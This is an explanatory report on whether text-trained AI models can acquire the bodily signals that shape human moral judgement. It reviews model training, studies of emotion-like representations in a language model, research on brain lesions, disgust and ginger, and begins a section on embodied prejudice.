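# Whether language-only training can give AI models the embodied signals behind moral judgement

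## What does it mean to ask whether words can carry a bodily signal?

People often have a bodily reaction to a moral question, such as a tight stomach or a racing heart, before they have an answer to it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no body and learn mainly from what people have written, yet they answer moral questions every day. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether lacking a body matters to a model's moral judgement, meaning its evaluation of an act, person or arrangement as right, wrong, good or bad.

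Three siblings, for example, plan to sell their mother's car while she is in hospital. Her eyesight is failing, and to avoid a quarrel they will tell her that the garage condemned it. The brother who proposes this has a good reply to every practical objection. The younger sister agrees with each step, yet her stomach tightens. She stops meeting his eye and says she would like to sleep on it. She can't explain until the next morning that what bothered her was the plan to use a lie to take away a decision that was their mother's to make.

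The tightening is a bodily signal, which means a change in the body, or the sensing of one, that can influence a judgement before, or without, being put into words. She noticed it through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger and nausea. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how sensors in the organs send signals up the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem, and then to regions of the cortex that continually map the body's condition. Affect is feeling in the broad sense, from a faint sense of good or bad to a full emotion, and hers that evening was faint. Her averted eyes and her stalling were nondiscursive, meaning that they did not work through language or explicit reasoning, though they did delay the sale. None of these terms implies that the signal was right,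 since a late lunch or an old grudge against her brother could have produced the same tightness.

The reason she gave the next morning doesn't prove what moved her the night before, either. *When Push Comes to Shove* (2020), a theoretical article from Osnabrück University, argues that embodied evaluations drive most moral action and that people give reasons largely as a way of narrating what they did. It cites an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed. When asked to explain their choice, they gave reasons that fitted the face they had rejected. Even if the article's larger thesis is wrong, this is a difficulty for anyone who learns about judgement from text, because text is full of stated reasons.

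"Carry" can also mean more than one thing. If the sister writes to a friend that her stomach turned, her words report the signal. If she writes only that the plan was unfair, the signal may still have influenced her words, even though they don't mention it. If the friend winces on reading the letter, the words have caused a new signal in the friend's body. A language model that reads the letter gets the report and perhaps the influence, though how much it can learn from them is a large, separate question. It has no body in which the words could cause a new signal.

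### How a language model is made

Training begins with prediction. Developers collect a very large body of text and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text itself supplies the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the values so as to make that answer more probable. In symbols, it tries to minimise

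$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that the writer in fact used. This first stage, pretraining, already gives a model cause to learn about feelings. As Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out, a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration will probably predict the reply better.

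Next, people or other models write example replies of the kind a good assistant would give, and the model learns to predict them in the same way it learned to predict the earlier text.

In the last stage, the model writes answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct) scores them. A method called reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists material that human trainers provide or generate among its data sources, and says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason at length before they reply.

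A text-only model's pretraining data and example answers are all text. The case of ratings is less clear. The rated answers are text too, but a human rater has a body, so a gut reaction could in principle reach the model through the rating without anyone describing it.

Strictly, language-only training means that a model's knowledge of the world comes from text alone. The term fits older systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) exactly, but the leading models of 2026 only approximately. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, but no audio or video. (It does mention speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data, so some speech presumably reached Opus 5 as transcripts.) It lists the preference data for reinforcement learning under images as well as text,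 so even the last stage of training went beyond language. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all its current models accept text and images and reply in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) adds audio and video to the inputs, as does its July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model built for reasoning about space and physical movement.

Pictures and sound give a model some grounding, that is, a connection of words or internal representations to perception, action or bodily states. They can tie the word "flinch" to the look of a flinch, but not to flinching itself. Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, a system's interaction with its surroundings, from internal embodiment, its continuous modelling of its own internal state. They write that nearly all the work on AI models has gone into the external kind. In their view, interoception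 is more than another input to add after vision and hearing, because an organism must keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits or die, a process called homeostasis. A model that watches a video of a thirsty man has no such limits to maintain. The idea that internal embodiment would improve a model's conduct was still a proposal in October 2025, when they wrote that nobody had yet applied it, in the biological sense, to such a model. "Language-only" is therefore a loose description of the leading systems' knowledge of how the world looks and sounds, but it remains close to accurate for signals from inside a body.

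### Knowledge, function and feeling

Suppose the sister describes the plan to a chatbot and it replies that it feels uneasy. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, and people often confuse them.

The knowledge claim is that the model represents what people feel and how they judge well enough to use the information in new cases. The function claim is that the model has an internal state that arises in situations where a person would feel uneasy, and that changes the model's behaviour as unease changes a person's. Such a state is a functional emotion, whether or not the model feels anything. The feeling claim is that the model experiences the unease. The reply is weak evidence for all three, because a system trained on human writing, and then trained to be a considerate assistant, could produce that sentence in any of the three cases.

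There is better evidence that models have moral knowledge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared rubrics written by leading models with rubrics written by people, each listing the considerations that a good moral analysis of a case should cover. The models' rubrics captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones, and the paper concludes that earlier reports of poor moral reasoning were overstated. This result measures what models can identify, and it would be the same if nothing inside them worked like concern.

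Testing for function requires looking inside the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from its internal activity. The patterns responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. For example, they shifted when the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in a message about taking a painkiller for back pain. So far, this is only further evidence of knowledge. The team then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and ranked 64 activities on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model was reading about an activity, that activity rose by 212 points on average. Strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303, which indicates that the patterns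 influence the model's preferences and are not merely correlated with them.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, say that the Anthropic results do not establish the function claim. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body for as long as the episode lasts. They find no such reorganisation in the results, only a learned concept that shifts the output as any other feature of the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a similar doubt. A model may represent fear while attributing it to the user or to somebody in a story, and steering the pattern may change the text simply because the model uses the concept to predict text. The paper calls for evidence of a structure that tracks the system's own history. The Anthropic team partly agrees. It says that the patterns do not by themselves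 keep a lasting record of anyone's emotional state, including the assistant's, although the model can recover one by looking back over the conversation.

Researchers disagree partly about how many of an emotion's functions a state must perform to count as a functional emotion. For the Anthropic team, it is enough that a model's representations of an emotion produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a person under the influence of that emotion. Goldenberg and Gross require more, but not a body. They accept that a crowd can be afraid, with attention narrowing and decisions speeding up across many people at once, and they would accept the equivalent in a machine. Anyone who says a model "has" functional emotions therefore needs to specify which of an emotion's functions the state performs.

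Whether a model feels anything is a further question. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply subjective experience. It is hard to see how such results could, since strengthening a pattern and watching the output change shows what the pattern causes, not whether anything is felt. Goldenberg and Gross do not treat conscious feeling as a condition of having an emotion, so when they deny that present models have emotions, they mean that the models lack states that function as emotions. Another writer might say the same and mean that models feel nothing.

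### Different verdicts and different routes

If a model does lack bodily signals, and has nothing that serves the same function, it could reach different conclusions from people. This report calls that a difference of verdict, meaning that the model has the same case and the same information as people but evaluates the case differently because the signal is missing. The information has to be the same because a model may otherwise differ only for lack of evidence. The sister could see how her brother hurried through the part about the garage, but a chatbot that receives a tidy summary may approve the plan because the summary leaves that out. Even when the information is equal, the difference might come from the ratings stage, or from whose writing filled the training data, rather than from a missing signal.

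Or the lack could show in the route the model takes to a verdict. If a model and a person reach the same verdict through different processes, their agreement in familiar cases doesn't guarantee agreement in unfamiliar ones. A chatbot might reject the siblings' plan because many people have written that it is wrong to deceive one's parents. That works until a plan resembles nothing people have written about, or its proposers describe it only in terms of care. A different route is not necessarily worse, because people also feel uneasy about things that are merely strange.

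Asking the model for its reasons will not reveal the route, just as it did not with the photographs. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the moral explanations of 13 models by stage, on a scale that runs from self-interest through respect for law to universal principle. The models clustered at the top, in stages 5 and 6, whereas most adults are at stage 4. The paper also found that some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

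A better test is to change details of the case and see which ones change the verdict. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, interviewed the philosopher Joshua May about a paper in *Nature* that he wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up the same distinction, along with what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. On May's account, a competent judge of a lie should care whether it protects a surprise party but not whether it is Monday. In the siblings' case, it should matter whether the mother had asked them to deal with the car, but not what colour the car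 is. Some models fail in a cruder way, and have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it called for a short open reply or a choice from a list.

People are susceptible to this too. *When Push Comes to Shove* describes a study in which 780 teachers marked identical physics answers. Their marks varied by up to a whole grade with the supposed sex of the pupil and the sex and experience of the teacher.

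Competence in May's sense is also separate from having a body. A model that weighed the right considerations by explicit reasoning alone would qualify, though by a different route from the sister's. It is debatable whether she qualified on the evening itself, since she was responding to something relevant but could not have said what. Some definitions of competence settle the question too early. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models lack it by definition, and no experiment is needed.

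Fewer experiments examine the route to a moral judgement than the judgement itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations concentrate on whether a model's moral judgements match people's. A model could score perfectly on such a test by either route.

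## Do bodily feelings shape people's moral judgements, or only accompany them?

The younger sister's stomach tightened before she could say what was wrong with the plan to sell her mother's car. This order suggests that the feeling led to her judgement, but she may have first registered the unfairness without words, and her body may then have reacted to it. In that case, she would have judged the plan the same way with a calm stomach. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing people whose brain injuries have blunted their feelings, disgusting volunteers before they judge a story, and giving volunteers ginger to settle their stomachs. Feelings seem to affect some judgements, but much less than the early disgust experiments suggested.

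### Four accounts of what a feeling does

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist, proposed in the 1990s that bodily states mark options as good or bad. Suppose a man lies to a friend, the friend finds out, and the man goes hot with shame. His brain links that kind of act to that bodily state. When he considers a similar lie years later, his brain brings back part of the state, or simulates it without changing the body, before he has worked out the consequences. The lie now feels like a bad idea, so he drops it or thinks harder about it. Damasio called the returning state a somatic, or bodily, marker. His hypothesis gives a central place to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Damasio, 2007) explains that the region has this role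 because it projects to the areas that carry out the bodily part of an emotional response, and because its neurons encode the emotional value of what a person perceives.

A somatic marker helps reasoning by shortening the list of options a person has to consider. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, gave reasoning a smaller role. In his social intuitionist model of 2001, a person who hears about an act immediately feels approval or revulsion, this feeling produces the judgement, and the person looks for reasons afterwards, mostly to persuade other people. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, quote his claim that moral intuitions "come first and directly cause moral judgments". Haidt's best-known case concerns Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use several forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most people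 condemn them, and typically continue to do so even after each reason they offer turns out not to fit the story. Haidt calls this reaction moral dumbfounding.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, assigns feeling and calculation to two processes that can compete. Much of his evidence comes from two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch and most would not push the man, although each act costs one life and saves five. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing somebody sets off an automatic negative reaction, which competes with the thought that it is better to save more lives. Flipping a switch is less disturbing to think about, so the calculation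 usually wins. (Psychologists call the answer that saves the most lives "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome.)

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Greene clarifies that the automatic reaction doesn't determine the judgement, because people can override their horror at pushing the man even though they can't make it go away. He once suggested that evolution gave people a specific aversion to hands-on harm, but he now thinks the reaction comes mostly from learning.

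The philosopher Peter Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, describes affect as a flexible learning system rather than a set of fast, fixed reflexes. He imagines a defence lawyer who has overwhelming evidence on her side but senses, without knowing why, that she is losing the jury. As the feeling grows, she gives up her detached, meticulous style, speaks from the heart, and wins. Her unease drew on years of experience with juries, and she used it thoughtfully, letting it and her explicit reasoning inform each other.

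Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, proposes a mechanism, found in animals as well as people, that could explain how feelings come to contain so much information. The brain forms an expectation of how good or bad an outcome will be, compares it with what happens, and adjusts the expectation when the two differ. A rat that has explored a maze mentally replays routes through it at rest, including some it has never taken. When it pauses at a junction, activity in its mental map runs ahead down each path, and if the food it expected fails to appear, it may turn round. Railton thinks that people build comparable models of the social world, with risks and benefits attached, and that moral intuitions draw on them. On his reading, Mark and Julie took a serious risk with their relationship, and people who condemn them without being able to say why may be responding to that risk, even though the story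 says that all went well.

These accounts predict different effects when a person loses normal feeling in adulthood. If feelings produce nearly all moral judgements, as a strong reading of Haidt implies, the loss should disturb moral judgement in general. Greene's account predicts a disturbance only where a repellent act would produce a better result. Damasio and Railton are concerned with choosing and learning as much as with stated opinions, so a questionnaire could miss much of what they describe.

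### Judgement after damage to the vmPFC

Koenigs and colleagues tested six adults with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. The patients' intelligence was generally intact, and people with such injuries still know the social and moral rules. But their skin did not respond normally to emotionally charged pictures, and a clinician rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The team compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to the action proposed in each. Of these, 18 had no moral content, 11 were "impersonal", like the switch case, and 21 were "personal", like the footbridge case.

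The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios like everyone else. They endorsed the harmful act more often in the personal ones, and the whole difference came from 13 scenarios that divided the comparison groups, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. On those 13, a patient's odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of a healthy subject and 5.4 times those of a subject with other brain damage. If a healthy subject had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient would have about an 82 per cent chance.

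The remaining eight personal scenarios included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected every one of these acts, and so did the comparison subjects, with a single exception. Yet an independent group of healthy people rated the eight scenarios as no less emotional than the 13. If normal feeling were necessary for condemning an emotionally repellent act, the patients should have wavered here too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When only one of those norms applied, it determined their judgement. When the two conflict, aversion inclines most people to refuse, but the patients lacked that aversion.

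Other studies connect the pattern more directly with the body. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes research by Moretto and colleagues in which healthy people were less willing to endorse the harm when their skin response to such a dilemma was stronger, while vmPFC patients did not produce the response before endorsing it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, rejected harm more often than the comparison group and had stronger skin responses. Arousal and refusal therefore moved together in both patient groups, even though the groups judged in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because hippocampal damage also impairs memory and the ability to picture a scene,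 and either problem could change how somebody weighs a dilemma.

There were only six patients, and their differences from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance. But *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results from people with frontal head injuries and from people with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes, so the basic finding looks secure, though its interpretation is less certain.

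The effects of vmPFC damage are hard to interpret because it does more than reduce emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, giving up money as if the offer had enraged them. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account of altered emotional responses can't explain both this result and the patients' moral judgements. Koenigs and colleagues reply that these patients have too little social emotion, such as guilt and compassion, and too little control over frustration, and that each task reveals one of these deficits. That is plausible, but it means the injury impairs at least two capacities.

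The damage may have removed something else. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) regulates emotion. Greene cites his own brain-imaging study, which attributes the raw reaction ("How bad do I feel about pushing?") to the amygdala, and the weighing of that reaction against the lives at stake to the vmPFC. On this view, patients may still have some of these feelings but fail to weigh them properly in their final judgement. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such cases, adds that vmPFC patients tend to ignore intentions and judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome. A failure to combine several considerations might cause that mistake, whereas a missing horror of violence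 wouldn't obviously do so.

Some people without brain injuries also have unusual emotional responses when making moral judgements. Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. The study of trait alexithymia found that people with more of this difficulty gave more utilitarian answers, which it attributed to weaker concern for the victim. An alexithymic person's heart may race like anyone else's, so the result has as much to do with recognising feelings and caring about others as with bodily reactions. Psychopathy combines shallow emotion and lack of remorse with persistent antisocial conduct, and Koenigs and colleagues cite it among the evidence that impaired emotion goes with disturbed moral behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether people with psychopathy fail to understand moral wrongs or understand them but care little, in which case they mainly lack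 motivation. Comparing people with and without these traits is not an experiment, because the groups may also differ in upbringing, attention or honesty about themselves, any of which could affect their answers.

### Adding disgust

Experimenters can assign feelings to people at random, which isn't possible in studies of injuries. They have mostly chosen disgust because, as Landy and Goodwin explain, it can come from something that involves no wrongdoing, such as a rotting carcass. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, so it would be no surprise if angry people judged more harshly. If disgust from a source unrelated to wrongdoing changes a moral judgement, the feeling itself must be responsible.

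Writers on disgust and moral judgement often conflate three hypotheses. The elicitation hypothesis is that judging an act to be wrong produces disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust from an unrelated source makes a judgement of wrongdoing more severe. The moralization hypothesis, the strongest of the three, is that disgust can make a morally neutral act seem wrong. If only the elicitation hypothesis is true, disgust accompanies moral judgement but does not shape it.

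Early experiments suggested that bodily feelings amplify moral judgements. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to make volunteers feel disgusted, and Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) had people make judgements in dirty surroundings or near a foul smell. Both teams reported harsher verdicts. The results of a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine and colleagues seemed even more striking. They gave 57 people water, sweet fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive that most people find revolting, and asked them to rate the wrongness of acts in six short stories. Psychologists often measure such effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The bitters group judged the acts more harshly than both the water group (*d* = 1.09) and the punch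 group (*d* = 1.22).

Landy and Goodwin then pooled 50 studies, published and unpublished, in which experimenters induced disgust before or during a moral judgement. The average effect size was 0.11, and the effect was strongest when tastes or smells induced the disgust. When they corrected for signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, the average fell to −0.01. They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many experiments had confounds that could have inflated it.

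Tastes had shown the strongest effect in that analysis. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 attempts to repeat the bitter-drink experiment, with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. Participants judged the original stories, which include a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and a politician who condemns corruption while taking bribes. The effects were much smaller than in 2011, some were in the opposite direction, and every confidence interval included zero. In one analysis, the bitter drink led to harsher ratings than water, but not harsher ratings than fruit punch. Disgust doesn't easily explain this, because fruit punch isn't disgusting. The results also did not support an earlier suggestion that conservatives are especially susceptible to the effect.

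Other results make it doubtful that disgust has a special influence on moral judgement. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked people to judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second experiment, disgust did affect judgements of what psychologists call purity violations, acts that people condemn as degrading or defiling, such as unusual sexual practices or eating forbidden food. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three earlier experiments with 1,239 participants in all and found that disgust had no effect on whether people behaved unethically.

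Amplification might still occur in some people. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports that images of disgusted faces have opposite effects on people depending on how easily they feel disgust. If that is right, an average near zero could hide real effects that cancel out. It would also explain why some experiments have found that disgust makes people more lenient. But this claim is more complicated than the original one, and it needs large replications before it can count for much against the pooled result.

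Surveys find that people who feel disgust more easily tend to judge more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in disgust account for about 5 per cent of the differences in severity. *Age and moral disgust*, a 2025 experiment with written cases, found the same tendency whatever the age of the person in the story. But it is unclear whether the disgust causes the severity. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often meet disgusting things, such as dog mess on a pavement, because somebody else has broken a rule. A person who is strict about rules will notice more such things and so feel more disgust. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-Evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also goes with more extreme judgements, on moral and non-moral matters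 alike, so some people may simply react strongly to everything.

### Taking nausea away

A bitter drink adds a feeling unrelated to the story. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, instead used ginger, which inhibits nausea, to weaken the feeling that the story itself arouses. In double-blind trials, volunteers swallowed a capsule of either ginger or a placebo. According to IFLScience, 242 people in the first study rated their disgust at photographs that ranged from rotten meat to a man vomiting into a toilet, and 306 people in the second rated how wrong purity violations were.

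Ginger reduced disgust in the first study and made moral judgements milder in the second and fourth. In the third, people who are very aware of their bodily sensations tended to judge more harshly than people who are not, and ginger removed that difference. Ginger is a stomach remedy, so it should not have had this effect if the harshness came purely from opinions about purity.

The effects had limits, most of which the researchers had predicted and registered in advance. They appeared only for moderately offensive cases. This makes sense, since slight queasiness should matter most when a person could go either way, and the vmPFC patients likewise differed from others only on scenarios that divided opinion. The effects were also limited to purity, and not all the items were clearly moral. One was about drinking water from an unused toilet bowl, and a volunteer who calls that less "wrong"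 after taking ginger may only mean that it is less revolting. The ginger studies are therefore decent evidence that nausea contributes to some judgements of purity, but little evidence about judgements of cheating, cruelty or the siblings' plan.

### From "accompanies" to "needed"

Moral judgement often comes with feeling. People say that wrongdoing disgusts them. After reading about a moral violation, they are more likely to complete REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving", and when a partner makes an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, they wrinkle their noses and raise their upper lips, as people do in disgust. These findings are open to dispute, because "disgusting" often means "infuriating" in everyday speech, and a wrinkled nose may be a deliberate signal of disapproval. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) suggests that researchers may agree on little more than that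 people describe some moral violations as disgusting and sometimes feel disgust at them. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* found that a nurse who changes an elderly patient's soiled sheets also arouses disgust, though nobody thinks she has done wrong. Most of the connection between disgust and immorality disappeared when the study separated immorality from the risk of infection.

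Even if feelings accompany moral judgements, the judgements may not need them. The judgement might cause the feeling, or a single appraisal, such as noticing that somebody has deceived a sick woman, might cause both. The feeling might also be one of several ways to reach the same verdict, so that it influences people who have it while people who lack it reach the verdict another way. Brain scans can't distinguish between these possibilities, as Koenigs and colleagues acknowledge, because activity in an emotional area could be a cause or a consequence of the judgement.

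Their own experiment provides stronger evidence, but they describe the result as support for a "necessary role for emotion" in generating certain judgements, which is true only in a restricted sense. An intact vmPFC, and perhaps normal social emotion, seems necessary for the usual pattern of answers to 13 difficult scenarios. Patients with vmPFC damage still made moral judgements and condemned the abandonment of a baby. The experiment also doesn't show that the patients were mistaken about the difficult cases, and many philosophers would agree with them.

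The failures with disgust show that a feeling from an irrelevant source hardly affects moral judgement, which doesn't justify the opposite conclusion either. The sister's unease came from the plan itself, so she could reasonably give it some weight while ignoring a bad taste in her mouth. The relevant test is to remove or weaken a feeling that the case itself causes, and far fewer experiments have done that.

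The body might also affect judgement through action rather than through the stomach or heart. *When Push Comes to Shove* describes a third version of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. People are noticeably more comfortable with that than with pushing him. A meta-analysis by Feltz and May of 101 experiments with more than 24,000 participants found that personal contact, usually involving physical force, was the one factor that reliably explained the difference. When Francis and colleagues put people on the footbridge in virtual reality and asked for a decision through a text prompt, most chose to push. In a follow-up, participants had to move a joystick or shove a mannequin, and the more the task involved their bodies, the more reluctant they became to push. *When Push Comes to Shove* takes this as evidence that the judgement itself is embodied,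 but people may equally have made the same judgement and found it harder to carry out. In either case, most of this research depends on typed answers to written dilemmas, which are an uncertain guide to what people would physically do.

### Can feelings that learned from biased experience be trusted?

Railton holds that moral feelings are the product of years of learning. Greene accepts most of this and says that the two of them differ mainly in emphasis, but he argues that a learned intuition is only as good as its training. The learner needs to train on cases that represent the problems to come. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The learner also needs feedback that rewards the right things. An apprentice could see every kind of fish in the sea and still learn badly from an instructor who is wrong about which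 ones are worth catching.

Greene thinks that ordinary life within a community meets both conditions reasonably well, so people's feelings about lying to a neighbour or shirking a shared task are usually sound. He thinks feelings are less reliable between communities with rival interests and values, because each group rewards its members for feeling as the group does. They are also unreliable in philosophers' puzzles, because people have too little experience of such cases. Almost everyone has learned that pushing people off high places is terrible, but in the footbridge case the usual connection between act and result no longer holds, so the feeling gives what he calls "the right answers to the wrong questions". *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that even if an intuition comes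 from a sophisticated learning mechanism, anyone who relies on it in an argument still needs to explain why it is trustworthy in that case.

Disgust is one example. On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Tracy's team concludes that people shouldn't condemn harmless acts just because they find them disgusting, and recommends a ginger ale before passing judgement. The worry is more serious when people feel disgust at a person rather than an act. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports an effect of this kind, and prejudice may depend on many such reactions.

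Railton answers that people learn morality by the same general methods they use to learn about causes and objects, and keep correcting their errors throughout life, rather than just absorbing their group's norms. They learn by watching how others fare as well as from their own rewards and punishments. Through sympathy they can simulate what an act is like for somebody else, and like the resting rat they can explore paths that nobody has yet taken. If a man who grew up hearing that a certain group is dangerous works with one of its members and his expectations keep failing, he may come to feel differently before he changes his stated opinion. Railton thinks such learning can produce new moral concepts and dramatic changes of outlook within a lifetime, so that people can come to feel that a practice is wrong while everyone around them accepts it.

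This shows that people's feelings can lose the bias of their upbringing, but not that they usually will. People can correct a mistaken feeling only if they notice the mistake, and the feeling often keeps them from the experiences that would reveal it. A man who is uneasy around a group may avoid its members, and so never learn that he is wrong. He then takes his unease for wisdom gained from experience. Greene's second condition is a further obstacle, because friends who share the unease will reward him for it. Feelings are open to correction, but only under conditions that a person or a society has to provide.

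### Learning, attention, motivation and the single verdict

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the role of affect" as one thing. A feeling could help a person learn what matters, draw their attention to something in the present case, move them to act, or sway a particular verdict, and each of these roles needs separate evidence.

The evidence that feelings help people learn morality is stronger than the questionnaire results suggest. The patients in the study by Koenigs and colleagues were all injured as adults, after decades of ordinary moral education with their feelings intact. Their sound judgements on easy cases may have drawn on what they had learned before their injuries. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the same part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, indifference to future consequences and repeated failure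 to respond to correction, as we would expect if feelings help to teach people right from wrong. However, such cases are rare, and early injuries can disrupt much else, including the ability to learn from consequences of any kind. Even if humans need feelings to learn morality, a language model might be able to start from what people have already learned and written down.

The effect of bodily feelings on attention deserves more study than it has had. The sister's tight stomach made her delay, which gave her time to work out what was wrong. Railton's lawyer benefited in the same way when she noticed that something had gone wrong with the jury before she knew what it was. Most experiments can't detect this kind of help because they give people a summary in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. A feeling could be nearly useless for judging such a summary and still be valuable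 to a person sitting at the table with her brothers. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the lesion and disgust studies provide almost no test of it.

There is good evidence that knowing what is right is not enough to make people do it. People with vmPFC damage can state social and moral norms but still behave badly in their own lives. Healthy people also fail to act on what they know. *When Push Comes to Shove* describes an experiment in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who needed medical help. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent stopped, compared with 10 per cent of those who were already late, and it made no difference whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan. Presumably nearly all of them thought that people should help. The experiment doesn't show that a stronger feeling would have made the late students stop, since they may have been too rushed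 to notice the man's condition. The patients are better evidence that feelings affect whether people act on their judgements, although trouble with planning and self-control could also explain some of their behaviour.

Researchers have studied the direct effect of bodily feelings on single verdicts more than any other effect, and the early claims for it have shrunk the most. Disgust unrelated to the case has little or no influence on average. Nausea caused by the case itself seems to make some moderate judgements about purity harsher, and normal social emotion probably discourages people from harming one person with their own hands to save several. Outside those areas, people can often reach the usual verdict by applying a rule they already know. If the lack of bodily signals changes a judge's conclusions, the change should be easiest to find in cases where familiar rules conflict and people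 disagree.

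## What part does bodily discomfort play in prejudice?

Prejudice can persist in people who sincerely reject it, because it can operate through bodily habit and feeling as well as through belief. In a well-known example of this embodied prejudice, George Yancy, a Black philosopher, enters an elevator in a suit and tie and finds a white woman inside. She doesn't speak, but her body shifts nervously, her heart beats faster, she clutches her purse, and she feels anxiety in the pit of her stomach. Yancy says she need not hate him for this to happen. She might even come to believe that her picture of Black men is false and still tense up the next time one gets in beside her.

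Yancy (2008), in *Black Bodies, White Gazes*, explains that the scene describes something many Black men have told him they experience, and that he doesn't mean it as an indictment of white women as such. He told KGOU (2017), a public radio station, that the name "elevator effect" came from the president of a college campus where he had lectured. The president's students had asked whether such a thing had ever happened to him, and the president said it had.

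### Can people be responsible for a flinch?

In *From Word to Flesh*, Rump bases an argument on Yancy's elevator example, starting with the claim that this kind of prejudice is nondiscursive. It consists of a stiffened posture, an averted gaze or a step to one side, which can occur without anyone saying or consciously thinking anything racist. News reports, films and conversation may have helped to produce the woman's reaction, but the reaction itself happens without words.

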